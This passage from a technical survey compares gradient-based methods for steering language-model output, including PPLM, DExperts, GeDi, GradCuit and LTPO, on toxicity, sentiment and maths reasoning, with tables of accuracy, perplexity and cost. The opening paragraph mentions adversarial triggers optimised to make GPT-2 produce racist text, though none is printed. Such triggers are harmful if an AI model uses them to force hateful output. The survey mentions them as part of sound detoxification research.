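Dathathri and colleagues tested detoxification on adversarial triggers, nonsensical strings that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. They generated 50 continuations for each of ten triggers, and four volunteers labelled the results as toxic or not. Toxic continuations fell from 318 of 500 (63.6 percent) to 23 of 500 (4.6 percent), with no reranking.

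Steering had a much smaller effect on ordinary prompts, each a single word for an ethnic or religious group. Across three such prompts, the number of toxic continuations fell from 15 of 150 without steering to 10 of 150 with it. The change was not statistically significant for any of the three prompts, and for one of them the number of toxic continuations rose from 4 to 5.

Part of PPLM's success on triggers may have little to do with toxicity. A trigger is a string that pushes one particular model into a rare state, and PPLM shifts the keys and values of the trigger's tokens, so almost any disturbance might break the effect. Steering with random shifts of the same size would test this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. It also gives no fluency ratings for the detoxified passages, so the effect of detoxification on fluency is unknown.

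### The DExperts comparison

Liu and colleagues, who developed DExperts, measured how PPLM affected fluency when applied to GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They retrained PPLM's classifier to fit this model, then generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 1,000 nontoxic openings of web sentences. They scored toxicity with Perspective API and computed perplexity with the larger GPT-2 XL.

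| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| DExperts (large) | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

PPLM raised the text's perplexity but left it about as toxic as before. DExperts had almost the same perplexity as PPLM and far lower toxicity, so a more cautious choice of steering strength for PPLM can't explain the difference in this test.

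Readers saw a smaller loss of quality than one would expect from the perplexity. In *ReproHum #0927-3*, González-Corbelle, Vivel-Couso and colleagues (2024) listed the results of the original human comparison and repeated it with 90 new evaluators. Both studies used 120 prompts, with two pairs of continuations per prompt and three people judging each pair.

| Fluency comparison | DExperts preferred | Equal | Other method preferred |
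|---|---|---|---|
| With PPLM, original | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| With PPLM, repeated | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| With the unmodified model, original | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| With the unmodified model, repeated | 35% | 32% | 33% |

Evaluators preferred DExperts to PPLM by six points both times, although the two had the same perplexity. They found little or no difference between DExperts and the unmodified model, although their perplexities differed by seven points. Six points is a small margin for about 240 pairs, but the agreement between two groups of evaluators makes it more credible. The evaluators did not compare PPLM with the unmodified model directly, so PPLM's own loss of fluency can only be inferred from these results, but it was probably small.

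Average perplexity was much worse in sentiment steering. Liu and colleagues chose neutral prompts, which the unmodified model continued positively and negatively about equally often, and slanted prompts, which it nearly always continued with the same sentiment. They used a separate classifier to count the positive continuations.

| Target | Method | Positive, neutral prompts | Positive, opposing prompts | Perplexity |
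|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unmodified model | 50.0% | 0.0% or 99.1% | 29.3 |
| Positive | PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 |
| Positive | DExperts (large) | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |
| Negative | PPLM | 39.1% | 89.7% | 181.8 |
| Negative | DExperts (large) | 3.8% | 36.0% | 45.9 |

Liu and colleagues traced the average perplexity of 142 to a few extreme passages, so a typical passage wasn't necessarily this bad. If 99 passages in 100 matched the unmodified model's 29.3, one with a perplexity of about 11,300 would raise the average to 142 without changing the median. Distinct scores didn't reveal these failures. PPLM's Dist-1 rose from 0.58 to 0.62 for positive text and 0.63 for negative text, as it would if the bad passages were full of odd words.

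### The GeDi comparison

Krause and colleagues found a smaller loss of fluency in an even larger model, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They used several methods, including their own, GeDi, to continue 50 book chapter openings. Two annotators rated every continuation from 1 to 5 for positive tone and for how much it resembled a book.

| Method | Positivity | Resemblance to a book |
|---|---|---|
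| Unmodified model | 3.18 | 4.18 |
| PPLM, positive | 3.53 | 4.14 |
| GeDi, positive | 3.65 | 4.19 |
| PPLM, negative | 2.62 | 3.96 |
| GeDi, negative | 1.98 | 4.02 |

The GeDi rows are for the version trained partly as a classifier. PPLM changed the tone in the right direction both times, by 0.35 and 0.56 points. Resemblance to a book barely fell for positive text and fell by 0.22 for negative text. GeDi moved the tone about twice as far toward negative, with a slightly smaller drop in resemblance. Resemblance to a book is only a rough stand-in for fluency, since clumsy prose can still read like a novel, but nonsense or endless repetition would probably score low.

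Krause and colleagues made a reasonable effort to run PPLM well. They tried five step sizes. They trained its classifier on the film-review data from the PPLM paper, partly because the PPLM researchers advised it and partly because another dataset had given weaker results. They used the same decoding rule for every method, always taking the most probable token and penalising words that had already appeared.

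### Why the results disagree

Reranking accounts for much of the difference in control. The 73.7 percent in the PPLM paper comes from choosing the best of ten passages, whereas Liu and colleagues counted all 25 continuations. Without reranking, PPLM's gain in the original test was only 12 points, as measured by the external classifier. On neutral prompts, Liu and colleagues measured gains of 11 points toward negative text and 3 toward positive. Their results are still weaker, but the gap is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

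The measured gain also depends on the scorer, since human judges saw a larger gain than a classifier measured in the same passages. The classifier labels every passage either positive or negative, so about half of neutral text counts as a success before any steering.

Dathathri and colleagues used no reranking for detoxification, so reranking cannot explain why their results conflict with those of Liu and colleagues. They found a large reduction in toxicity on adversarial triggers, but almost no effect on ordinary prompts, which is close to what Liu and colleagues found. The difference in prompts can therefore explain most of the conflict.

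But other teams reduced toxicity with PPLM on ordinary prompts. Welbl and colleagues did so with the same collection of prompts as Liu and colleagues. They also quote an earlier average maximum toxicity of 0.32 for PPLM on GPT-2. That figure comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced the collection, and is far below the 0.520 in the DExperts paper.

*RealToxicityPrompts* measured how well the detoxified models predicted existing web text with steering switched on, and found perplexities similar to GPT-2's. This doesn't show how much fluency the models lost when generating text, because a model can predict the next word of a well-written page and still get stuck in a loop when it continues its own output. The result may not hold for other kinds of text either, since PPLM more than doubled perplexity on ordinary tweets in the study of dialects.

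Model size is a poor explanation for the failures on GPT-2 Large. PPLM had a measurable effect on two models about twice as large, one with 1.4 billion parameters used by Welbl and colleagues and one with 1.5 billion used by Krause and colleagues. A larger model may need larger steps, but size alone would justify only a small increase. Each key in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers instead of 1,024, so a step of the same length changes a typical number by about 11 percent less. Liu and colleagues used a step size ten times the PPLM paper's value for detoxification, and the fivefold difference between versions of the code might account for more of that increase than model size does.

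PPLM's settings are the most likely cause of the extreme perplexities. Ten updates of 0.20 can shift each layer's stored keys and values by up to 2.0 for a single token, compared with 0.3 in the original sentiment experiments. Liu and colleagues had tuned this step size for toxicity alone, where it raised perplexity only from 25 to 33. The same step size may be far too large with another classifier.

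A large step can't be the whole cause, because Krause and colleagues used an even larger step of 0.25 without an obvious collapse. Their decoding rule probably helped, since always taking the most probable token excludes rare words and penalizing repeated words discourages loops. The PPLM paper sampled from the ten most probable tokens, which also excludes most strange choices. Liu and colleagues sampled from the smallest set of tokens that held 90 percent of the probability. If steering spreads probability thinly over the vocabulary, this set can grow to hundreds of tokens, many of them nonsense in context.

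This explanation fits the three results, but no study has varied the step size and the decoding rule separately. The GeDi comparison was also too small to rule out rare failures. If one passage in 100 collapsed, a sample of 50 would contain no such passage about 60 percent of the time.

Passage length exaggerates the contrast. One token with a probability of one in a billion multiplies perplexity by 2.8 in a 20-token passage, but by only 1.5 in a 50-token passage. The short continuations in the DExperts tests were therefore more likely to produce extreme perplexities than the longer passages in the PPLM paper. The two papers also used different language models to compute perplexity, so only changes from each paper's baseline are comparable.

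### Comparing fluency at equal success

Most of these comparisons run each method at one strength and report its control and fluency. This shows which method is better only when one wins on both measures, as DExperts did against PPLM. In the same sentiment test, a model that Liu and colleagues trained further on positive web text wrote positive continuations 77 percent of the time at a perplexity of 30.5, while DExperts reached 94 percent at 45.8. The table doesn't show whether DExperts, turned down to 77 percent, would have a perplexity above or below 30.5.

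A fair test would compare fluency at the same rate of success:

1. Give every method the same language model, prompts, passage length and decoding rule.
2. Tune each method for each task on separate prompts, then run it at a range of strengths from zero to the point where the text collapses.
3. Measure success with human judges, or with a classifier that none of the methods uses for guidance.
4. Find the strength at which each method succeeds on, say, 60 percent of passages, and repeat this for a lower and a higher target.
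5. Have the same people rate the passages from all the methods in one session, in random order, for both fluency and sense.

Liu and colleagues plotted sentiment against perplexity for DExperts at many steering strengths, using 1,000 neutral prompts. The curve was smooth, and they set the strength near the point where further steering began to reduce fluency more for each gain in sentiment. They didn't plot a curve for PPLM, and doing so would have been very slow because PPLM took over 25 seconds per continuation.

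To separate the effect of reranking from that of steering, a comparison should apply reranking to every method or to none, and should give the unmodified model as many samples as it can generate in the computing time of one steered passage. The PPLM paper already has one nearly matched comparison. On sentiment, reranking alone and gradient updates alone both reached about 40 percent accuracy, and reranking scored 0.86 points higher on fluency. The paper stopped at ten samples, so it is unknown whether reranking would still be more fluent at 70 percent accuracy.

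The baseline for fluency should be unsteered passages that already have the attribute. An angry complaint may be less predictable than a neutral description even when a person writes both, and comparing steered text with all unsteered text would make that difference look like damage from steering. Such passages are hard to collect when the attribute is rare, but a few hundred would be enough.

The differences in fluency are small, so detecting them takes many passages. If ratings vary as much as they did in the PPLM sentiment test, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference requires about 480 passages from each method. The original test had 90. For perplexity, the median and the share of collapsed passages would be more informative than the mean. A passage could count as collapsed if its perplexity falls outside the range that covers 99 percent of unsteered passages, which would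 catch both loops (too low) and nonsense (too high).

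## Steering toward a reward or a correct answer

A passage steered toward science succeeds if it is readable and on topic, but a solution to a maths problem must also be correct. Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, asked Mistral-7B how much a host would spend on party bags at $2 each, with 0.75 bags for each of 16 guests. The unsteered model answered "$12.", a mistake that no measure of fluency would reveal. With steering, it multiplied 16 by 0.75 to get 12 bags, multiplied that by $2 and answered $24.

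Scoring correctness directly would require the answer, so these methods steer toward a substitute. The substitute may be a learned reward, the model's confidence in its own predictions, or a sign of step-by-step reasoning. Steering can increase any of these without making the answer correct.

### RE-Control and the value of an unfinished answer

Kong and colleagues applied hidden-state steering to human preferences in 2024 with a method called RE-Control. As *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) describes it, RE-Control adds a vector uₜ to the last hidden state zₜ, just before the matrix that produces the logits:

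next-token distribution = softmax( W(zₜ + uₜ) + b )

Gradient ascent on a value function V determines uₜ. V is a small network that estimates the finished answer's reward from the current hidden state. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) classifies this approach as state-space control.

Training V requires a large set of hidden states, responses and rewards. Kong and colleagues used 349,000 prompts from SHP, a dataset of human preferences. A successor to their method, *Pref-CTRL* (2026), keeps the same kind of network and adds training losses that use the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses.

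PPLM's classifier scores the text so far, whereas RE-Control's value function V predicts how the finished text will score, much as FUDGE's predictors do. The backward pass also takes little compute, because it goes only through V. But RE-Control changes the hidden state after the last attention block, so its change, unlike PPLM's, can affect later text only through the token it helps select.

*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) adjusts a whole response by following the gradient of the reward itself. It argues against training a separate value model and against editing one token at a time.

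A preference reward partly measures fluency, since people rarely prefer garbled answers, but fluency still needs a separate check, such as the coherence and diversity scores that Entesari and colleagues used. They steered the same final hidden state and let best-of-N, which reranks responses by reward, use as many responses as their own method generated.

### Eliciting step-by-step reasoning from a base model

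A base model has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. If it always picks the most probable token, it often answers a problem directly, but some of its other possible answers include a chain of thought, which is a series of written intermediate steps.

Wang, Ma and Xu used this variety to train a classifier. They had Mistral-7B answer problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, ten times each, starting from a different first token each time. GPT-4o then labelled the answers as reasoned or direct, which gave about 2,000 examples. For each layer, they trained a small network f to predict from a hidden state which kind of answer it came from. They describe the reasoned examples as correct solutions, but they asked GPT-4o only whether an answer shows its steps, so the classifier detects step-by-step reasoning whether or not it is sound.

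The objective comes from Bayes' rule, applied to a hidden state h instead of a text. If c is the condition that the state belongs to a reasoned answer, then

p(h|c) ∝ p(c|h) · p(h)

The classifier supplies p(c|h). For p(h), the method assumes a bell curve centred on the original state h₀, with the same variance σ² in every direction:

log p(h) = −‖h − h₀‖² / 2σ² + constant

Taking logs and writing λ for 1/σ² gives the quantity to maximise:

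log f(h) − (λ/2) · ‖h − h₀‖²

The slope of the second term is −λ(h − h₀), a pull back toward the original state that grows with distance. Each update is

h ← h + αₜ · [ ∇log f(h) − λ(h − h₀) ] + √αₜ · z

where z is random noise, with an independent standard normal value for every number in h. The step size adapts to the classifier's output:

αₜ = α₀ · |τ − f(h)| / (1 + f(h₀))

The main experiments used α₀ = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and a target τ of 0.9. Steps shrink as f(h) approaches 0.9, and the loop ends once f(h) exceeds 0.9 or after 200 updates. During generation, the method doesn't change a state that the classifier already scores at 0.5 or higher. It backpropagates only through the classifier, as K-Steering does.

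The published pseudocode divides by f(h₀) where the formula has 1 + f(h₀). When f(h₀) = 0.1, the first step size is 0.07 by the formula and 0.8 by the pseudocode, so it is worth trying both when reimplementing the method.

The noise may matter more than the gradient. A hidden state in Mistral-7B has 4,096 numbers, so at a step size of 0.07 the noise alone moves it by a distance of about 17. The gradient would need a length of about 240 to move it as far. Wang, Ma and Xu add the noise to help the search explore and to bring it closer to true sampling, although their method stops at the first state that satisfies the classifier, which a true sampler would not do. They varied λ, τ and the choice of layers but did not test the method without noise.

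They steered the half of the layers where the classifier was most accurate and always chose the most probable token. The next table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems.

| Model | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, steered | MultiArith, unsteered | MultiArith, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.3% | 18.2% | 15.6% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 21.6% | 28.8% | 30.6% | 45.1% |
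| Qwen1.5-4B | 49.3% | 51.3% | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| Phi-1.5 | 5.7% | 6.7% | 7.8% | 16.7% |

The method gained 1 to 6 points on four tests of common sense and logic. It beat all five of the other methods, which add a fixed vector or project the hidden state, in 28 of 32 combinations of model and test. The choice of layers mattered. On GSM8K, steering only the best tenth of Mistral's layers was enough to reach 15.9 percent.

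The experiments do not compare steering with repeated sampling or with a prompt that simply asks for the steps. A steered token took about 0.34 seconds and an unsteered one 0.04, and steered answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 16. The unsteered model could therefore write eight 68-token answers in the time it took to write one with steering. Those eight samples would be a strong baseline, because the method starts from the observation that several samples often include a reasoned answer.

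Unlike most studies of reasoning, this one measured text quality. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.99 increased Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 13.6 to 18.5 percent, with small losses in quality. Perplexity rose from 5.32 to 5.65, and the entropy of two- and three-token runs, a measure of variety, fell from 5.56 to 5.24. But GPT-4o rated the answers for visible reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average reached only 0.27, so many steered answers probably still showed little working.

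### Distance in state space and change in output

The Gaussian prior limits how far a hidden state moves, whereas PPLM's KL term limits how much the next-token probabilities change. The two limits can give completely different results. Suppose three changes to the last hidden state each have length 1 and affect the logits as follows.

| Effect on the logits | Distance penalty, λ = 0.01 | KL divergence |
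|---|---|---|
| Every logit rises by 1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Only "all" rises by 1, from a probability of 0.44 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| Only "telescope" rises by 1, from a probability of one in a million | 0.005 | 0.000001 |

Entesari and colleagues prove that, for a change to the hidden state just before the final matrix, the KL divergence is at most half the squared length of the change, times a constant that depends on the matrix. A small enough change there is therefore guaranteed to have little effect on the output, though a large change won't necessarily have a large effect. The bound doesn't cover changes in the middle layers, where Wang, Ma and Xu mostly found their best classifiers.

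In the middle layers, distance reflects some changes that KL divergence can miss. A change that leaves the next token's probabilities alone may still alter the keys and values used for later tokens, so the KL divergence for the next token would be zero and the damage would appear a few words later. The distance penalty also takes much less compute, because its gradient needs only one subtraction, while the gradient of the KL term has to pass through the rest of the language model. That is a large practical advantage for a method that may make 200 updates to a state.

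Neither penalty measures whether the new state resembles one that ordinary text produces. A Gaussian prior depends only on distance from h₀, so at equal distances it assigns the same probability to a state typical of some other sentence and a state that no sentence would produce.

At λ = 0.01, the prior is also very weak. Its standard deviation is 10 for each number in the state, so a random draw would typically lie about 640 from the original state. Raising f from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the objective by 2.2, while moving a distance of 10 lowers it by only 0.5. In the researchers' own test, values of λ from 0 to 0.1 gave nearly the same classifier scores and distances. As with PPLM, the number and size of the steps probably restrain the method more than the penalty does.

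The same test raises doubts about whether the prior protects fluency at all. Wang, Ma and Xu report that language quality dropped significantly once λ exceeded 0.01, even though larger values of λ kept the state closer to h₀. If staying close to h₀ preserved fluency, quality should have improved.

### ∇-Reasoner revises the logits of a draft

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, optimise logits, as DELOREAN and COLD do, and leave the hidden states alone. Their method uses the gradient of a reward model to reconsider one token at a time:

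1. Write a complete answer from the current position and keep the logits for every token.
2. Adjust those logits with 20 gradient updates.
3. Draw a new token for the current position from its adjusted logits.
4. If the token has changed, let the unmodified model write a new answer from there.
5. Keep the new token only if the new answer has a higher reward, then move to the next position.

For a prompt x and an answer y, the updates in step 2 minimise

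L(y) = −λ · r(y|x) − log p(y|x)

where r is the reward and p is the language model's probability. A straight-through estimate carries the gradient past the discrete tokens.

The gradient for one token has three parts, which reflect how probable the token is given the words before it, how well the words after it follow from it, and how it affects the reward. The second and third parts propagate backward through attention, so a bad ending can influence the choice of an early token.

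In one example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150 percent. The unsteered model calculated the new value as 80,000 × 1.5 and got a loss of $10,000. ∇-Reasoner changed the first multiplication sign to a plus and, after a second revision, calculated the value as 80,000 + 120,000 = 200,000, which gave a profit of $70,000.

The log-probability term favours fluent drafts, but the procedure probably does more to protect fluency, because the optimised draft contributes at most one token to the output and the unmodified model generates everything after it.

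The updates are also small. Their learning rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the optimiser, a version of Adam, usually moves each logit by no more than about the learning rate. Twenty updates can therefore shift a logit by only about 0.1. At the sampling temperature of 0.5, that changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of about 1.5, so the gradient can change which token is more likely only when their probabilities are already close. ∇-Reasoner skips tokens where the model is confident or the gradient is small, which avoids 89 percent of the optimisation steps.

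The main tests used mathematics problems and reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The next table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Self-consistency picks the most common of eight answers, and best-of-8 picks the one with the highest reward. ∇-Reasoner could generate at most eight full or partial answers.

| Model | One greedy answer | Self-consistency | Best-of-8 | ∇-Reasoner |
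|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 43.8% | 69.8% | 70.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.2% | 76.6% | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.6% | 54.8% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

Sampling alone gives most of the improvement over a single answer. ∇-Reasoner beats the better sampling method by 0.8 to 2.6 points, based on one run on 500 problems. On the 2025 AIME, which is harder, self-consistency beat ∇-Reasoner with both Qwen models, by 20.0 to 15.0 percent with one and 22.5 to 20.0 percent with the other.

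Whether the budgets were equal depends on the unit of measurement. In a simulated run on 83 problems, ∇-Reasoner took 152 seconds and best-of-8 took 136, but ∇-Reasoner did 26 times as much arithmetic. The times were similar because a gradient pass handles all the tokens of a draft in parallel. With that much arithmetic, best-of-N could draw about 200 answers instead of eight. Wang, Cai and colleagues report savings of up to 40 percent in "model calls", which count a pass over a whole draft the same as a pass for one token.

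∇-Reasoner does not report accuracy without the gradient, but it does report that step 5 rejects 29 to 40 percent of candidates. In best-of-8 sampling, about 66 percent of new samples failed to beat the best one so far. The difference suggests that the gradient helps. However, best-of-8 restarts every answer from the beginning, while ∇-Reasoner keeps the text before the revised token, which could also lower the rejection rate. Redrawing the same tokens from their original logits would separate the two effects.

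The method keeps or rejects a revision based only on the reward model's score, so a wrong answer with a higher score will replace a correct one. A larger reward model raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. The study measures accuracy and compute use, but not text quality.

### GradCuit and credit assignment

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) return to hidden states in *GradCuit*. They add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to think step by step, and adjust the middle-layer hidden states of that sentence's tokens. These states sit between the question and the answer, so every token of the answer can attend to them.

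The model first writes an answer by always taking the most probable token. The same model then judges the final result, without seeing the reasoning. If it accepts the result, the reward R is 0 and the process stops. If it rejects the result, R is −1, and GradCuit updates the latent states and writes a new answer, up to ten times. The slope for latent state zᵢ is

R · Σₜ ∂log p(xₜ | earlier tokens, z) / ∂zᵢ

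where the sum covers every token xₜ of the answer. The tokens stay fixed during this calculation, so the gradient doesn't have to cross a sampling step.

An earlier method, LatentSeek, places its latent states at the model's output and decodes each into one token, so the slope for a state includes only the log probability of that token. In an answer of 300 tokens, the slope for LatentSeek's third latent state comes from the third token alone, while the slope for each of GradCuit's states comes from all 300. GradCuit's slopes therefore trace how each latent state influenced the answer, which Yu and colleagues call credit assignment. The slopes can't locate a mistake, though, because a correct first step and a later error carry the same reward.

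With a reward of −1, the update lowers the probability of every token in the rejected answer. It moves the model away from one wrong answer without indicating where the right one lies. An ablation over five models and three benchmarks shows how much this helps:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chain-of-thought prompt | 60.5% |
| Added sentence, no updates | 62.0% |
| Random updates | 64.2% |
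| Updates from the reward gradient | 66.6% |

The gradient accounts for at most 2.4 of the 6.1 points gained, and the comparison with random updates is uneven because the random updates are much smaller. Each has a total length of 0.001, while the optimiser in the full method changes every number in the hidden states by about 0.001. For a 13-token sentence in Llama-3.2-3B, this makes the gradient's update about 200 times as long. The random updates still added 2.2 points, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from retrying until the answer passes the model's own check.

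The main comparison used two answer formats and covered models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GradCuit averaged 64.5 percent, compared with 62.1 for self-consistency with five samples, 60.8 for LatentSeek and 57.9 for an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. Choosing among five samples with the same self-verifier gave 60.1.

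GradCuit generated an average of 2.4 answers per problem, though difficult problems could get 11, while the sampling methods generated five. But GradCuit also had to verify each answer and run a gradient pass for each update. The sampling methods ran at a temperature of 1.0, which may have hurt the smaller models. A fairer baseline would draw samples one at a time, stop at the first one the verifier accepts, and have the same total computing time as GradCuit.

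GradCuit has no penalty for distance or loss of fluency, but ten updates of this size can move each number by only about 0.01. Its accuracy on MATH-500 with Llama-3.2-3B stayed between 51.4 and 53.8 percent as the learning rate varied fourfold. It worked best with latent states a quarter to halfway through the layers.

The evidence on text quality consists of a few examples. In one, LatentSeek's revised answer is wrong and contains the repetition "that that", while GradCuit corrects an answer from 20 to 17 in clean prose.

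### Estimating the gradient from perturbations

Latent Thought Policy Optimization (LTPO) also adjusts vectors for each problem but never runs a backward pass. Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, add several placeholder tokens to the prompt and optimise their embeddings, H. At each step the method adds random noise ε with standard deviation σ, runs the model forward, and measures a reward R. It then updates

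H ← H + η · R(H + ε) · ε / σ²

where η is the learning rate. Perturbations with a high reward pull H further in their direction, so the average update follows the gradient of the expected reward. This is REINFORCE applied to vectors instead of tokens.

LTPO rewards the model's confidence, which it measures at each placeholder by averaging the negative log probabilities of the k most probable next tokens. This average rises with certainty because a dominant token leaves little probability for the others. The four words of the toy vocabulary score 1.59, while a distribution of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 3.46. Ye and colleagues call the reward non-differentiable, but it is a smooth function of the logits except where the top k tokens change, so a backward pass could have computed its gradient.

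In practice, LTPO resembles a random search. With the GSM8K settings for Llama-3.1-8B and a reward of 5, the noise shifts each number in the vectors by about 10, while the update shifts it by about 0.005. Using the highest-reward vectors found during the search also worked better than using the final ones.

On five sets of mathematics problems, LTPO raised that model's average accuracy from 42.4 to 48.7 percent. Untuned placeholders alone reached 45.9. The 48.7 result used LTPO settings tuned separately for each benchmark; with one fixed configuration, the average was 46.8. With that configuration, LTPO scored below the untuned placeholders on all three large benchmarks and above them only on the two AIME sets, by one problem out of 30 (3.3 points) on each.

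LTPO is fast, however. On the 2024 AIME problems, the search took 1.9 seconds, but the answers were half as long as with ordinary prompting, so the total time fell from 63 to 32 seconds. The study doesn't compare LTPO with drawing several samples, and it measures accuracy, time and length but not the quality of the text.

Ye and colleagues prove that a small step toward higher confidence improves expected correctness only if the gradients of the two point in broadly the same direction. They illustrate what happens otherwise with a problem that asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The correct answer, 2220, had a reward of 4.78, but LTPO produced 120, which had a reward of 6.38. Its solution had nine orderly steps and ended with the false claim that 120 contains only the digits 0 and 2.

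## When gradient steering is worth its cost

PPLM is so slow that its running time often determines whether it can be used. Liu and colleagues timed GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) generating continuations of up to 20 tokens on one Nvidia Quadro 6000 GPU.

| Method | Seconds per continuation | Multiple of unsteered time |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.094 | 1 |
| DExperts, small guiding models | 0.186 | 2.0 |
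| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 |
| DExperts, large guiding models | 0.334 | 3.6 |
| PPLM, ten updates per token | 25.39 | 270 |

At that speed, generating 25 continuations for each of the 1,000 prompts in their toxicity test would take about a week on one such GPU. The other methods ran on 10,000 prompts, which would have taken PPLM over two months.

Krause and colleagues timed GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) as it generated passages of 256 tokens. Each token took 0.060 seconds without steering, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM, which again used ten updates. GeDi was 33 times as fast as PPLM. A full passage took about 15 seconds without steering and 13 minutes with PPLM.

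PPLM was 270 times slower than ordinary generation in one test and 52 times slower in the other. The two ratios differ mainly because of the unsteered times. PPLM took 1.3 seconds per token on the smaller model and 3.1 on the larger, roughly in line with their sizes, but unsteered generation took 0.005 and 0.060 seconds, a 13-fold difference. Liu and colleagues probably generated several unsteered continuations at once, which lowers the average time for each. The factor of 52 is close to the earlier estimate of 42 from counting passes, so it's the better guide for someone generating one text at a time.

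PPLM saves training time in return for slower generation, but sometimes less than one would expect. *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, 2020) compared it with fine-tuning on a dialogue model of 2.7 billion parameters. For sentiment, PPLM's classifier took 0.4 hours to train on eight GPUs, and fine-tuning took 10.5. Each generation then took 69.4 seconds with PPLM and 3.0 with the fine-tuned model. In GPU time, the training saving is used up after about 4,400 generations. The true number is lower, because the researchers also fine-tuned PPLM's base model on unlabelled reviews, which the 0.4 hours doesn't include.

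With 217 conversational styles, training PPLM's classifier took 13.5 hours, longer than the 9.6 hours for fine-tuning, although the classifier used much less memory. PPLM produced the requested style only 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent for fine-tuning and 0.5 percent by chance.

Gradient methods for reasoning are slow too. *Amortized Latent Steering* (Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) reports that LatentSeek took 47.0 seconds per MATH-500 problem with Qwen-2.5-7B on one H200 GPU, compared with 9.9 seconds for ordinary decoding. With Llama-3.1-8B, the times were 106.8 and 10.8 seconds. The paper proposes replacing LatentSeek's search with a vector computed in advance, but its evidence that the vector helps is weak, because Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 was just as high with the vector's strength set to zero.

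Other methods keep some of the flexibility without sending gradients through the language model. *Latent Reward Steering* (2026) converts a hidden state into a sparse code, follows the gradient of a small reward model on that code, and adds only the resulting change back to the hidden state. It also skips tokens that a separate rule marks as not needing steering. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) edits the stored attention values, as PPLM does, but only once, after a single forward pass over the prompt. Each new token then takes the same compute as in ordinary generation.

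### Memory, access and shared servers

A backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass that ordinary generation can discard immediately. PPLM also has to store ΔH and its gradient, each as large as the key-value history. In GPT-2 with 345 million weights, the two add about 5 million numbers for a 50-token text, which is comparatively little, but 98 million for 1,000 tokens, more than a quarter of the number of weights. Smith and colleagues found that PPLM and the fine-tuned model each used 65 percent of one GPU's memory. Their texts were short dialogue replies, so the result may not hold for long documents.

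Access is a stricter limit, because gradient steering requires the model's weights and software that can compute gradients through the model. This rules out most models that companies offer only through an online interface. Reweighting methods such as DExperts need only next-token probabilities. Liu and colleagues applied DExperts to GPT-3 Ada through an interface that returned just the 100 most probable tokens, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52 to 11 percent.

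Gradient steering is also harder to run when a server handles many users at once. A server normally advances many texts in one pass, since they all use the same weights. Steered texts can in principle share a pass too, because each user already has a separate key-value history to perturb. But a steered text may need ten rounds of updates before its next token, while an unsteered one needs none, so the server must either delay the faster texts or regroup them at every token. The software must also compute each user's gradient length separately, or a large gradient in one text would shrink the steps in another.

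### Steering once and training an adapter

If a user needs the same attribute many times, they can limit the gradient computation to a one-time setup. Madotto and colleagues used PPLM to generate responses with a chosen attribute, then trained a small add-on network, called a residual adapter, to imitate them. Generating text with the adapter requires no gradients.

An adapter follows each layer of DialoGPT, whose own weights stay frozen. It turns a layer's hidden state o into

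o + ReLU( LN(o) · Wᴱ ) · Wᴰ

LN rescales the state, Wᴱ compresses it to b numbers, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and Wᴰ expands the result back to the original size. With 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per state, b = 100 would add 4.9 million weights, or about 1.4 percent of the model. Madotto and colleagues report adding less than 1.5 percent per attribute.

The experiment used 1,100 conversation openings from 100 dialogues, 80 percent for training the adapters and the rest for testing. Every system tested reranked ten candidate responses. *Taming the Beast* (Madotto, 2021) gives the full results. The percentages in the next table are the shares of responses that a separate classifier assigned to the requested class.

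| System | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Positive | Negative | Business | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 39.6 | 0.22 | 65.7% | 19.4% | 17.4% | 27.9% |
| Weighted decoding | 53.0 | 0.25 | 58.2% | 28.9% | 19.4% | 36.8% |
| PPLM | 45.9 | 0.24 | 75.1% | 51.7% | 47.3% | 59.2% |
| Adapter | 41.6 | 0.17 | 93.0% | 73.1% | 68.7% | 83.1% |

The adapters outperformed PPLM, which generated their training data, probably because they were trained on the best of ten PPLM responses and the test again selected the best of ten. In human comparisons, the adapters also matched the requested attribute significantly more often than PPLM did. Ratings of how human the four systems sounded did not differ significantly.

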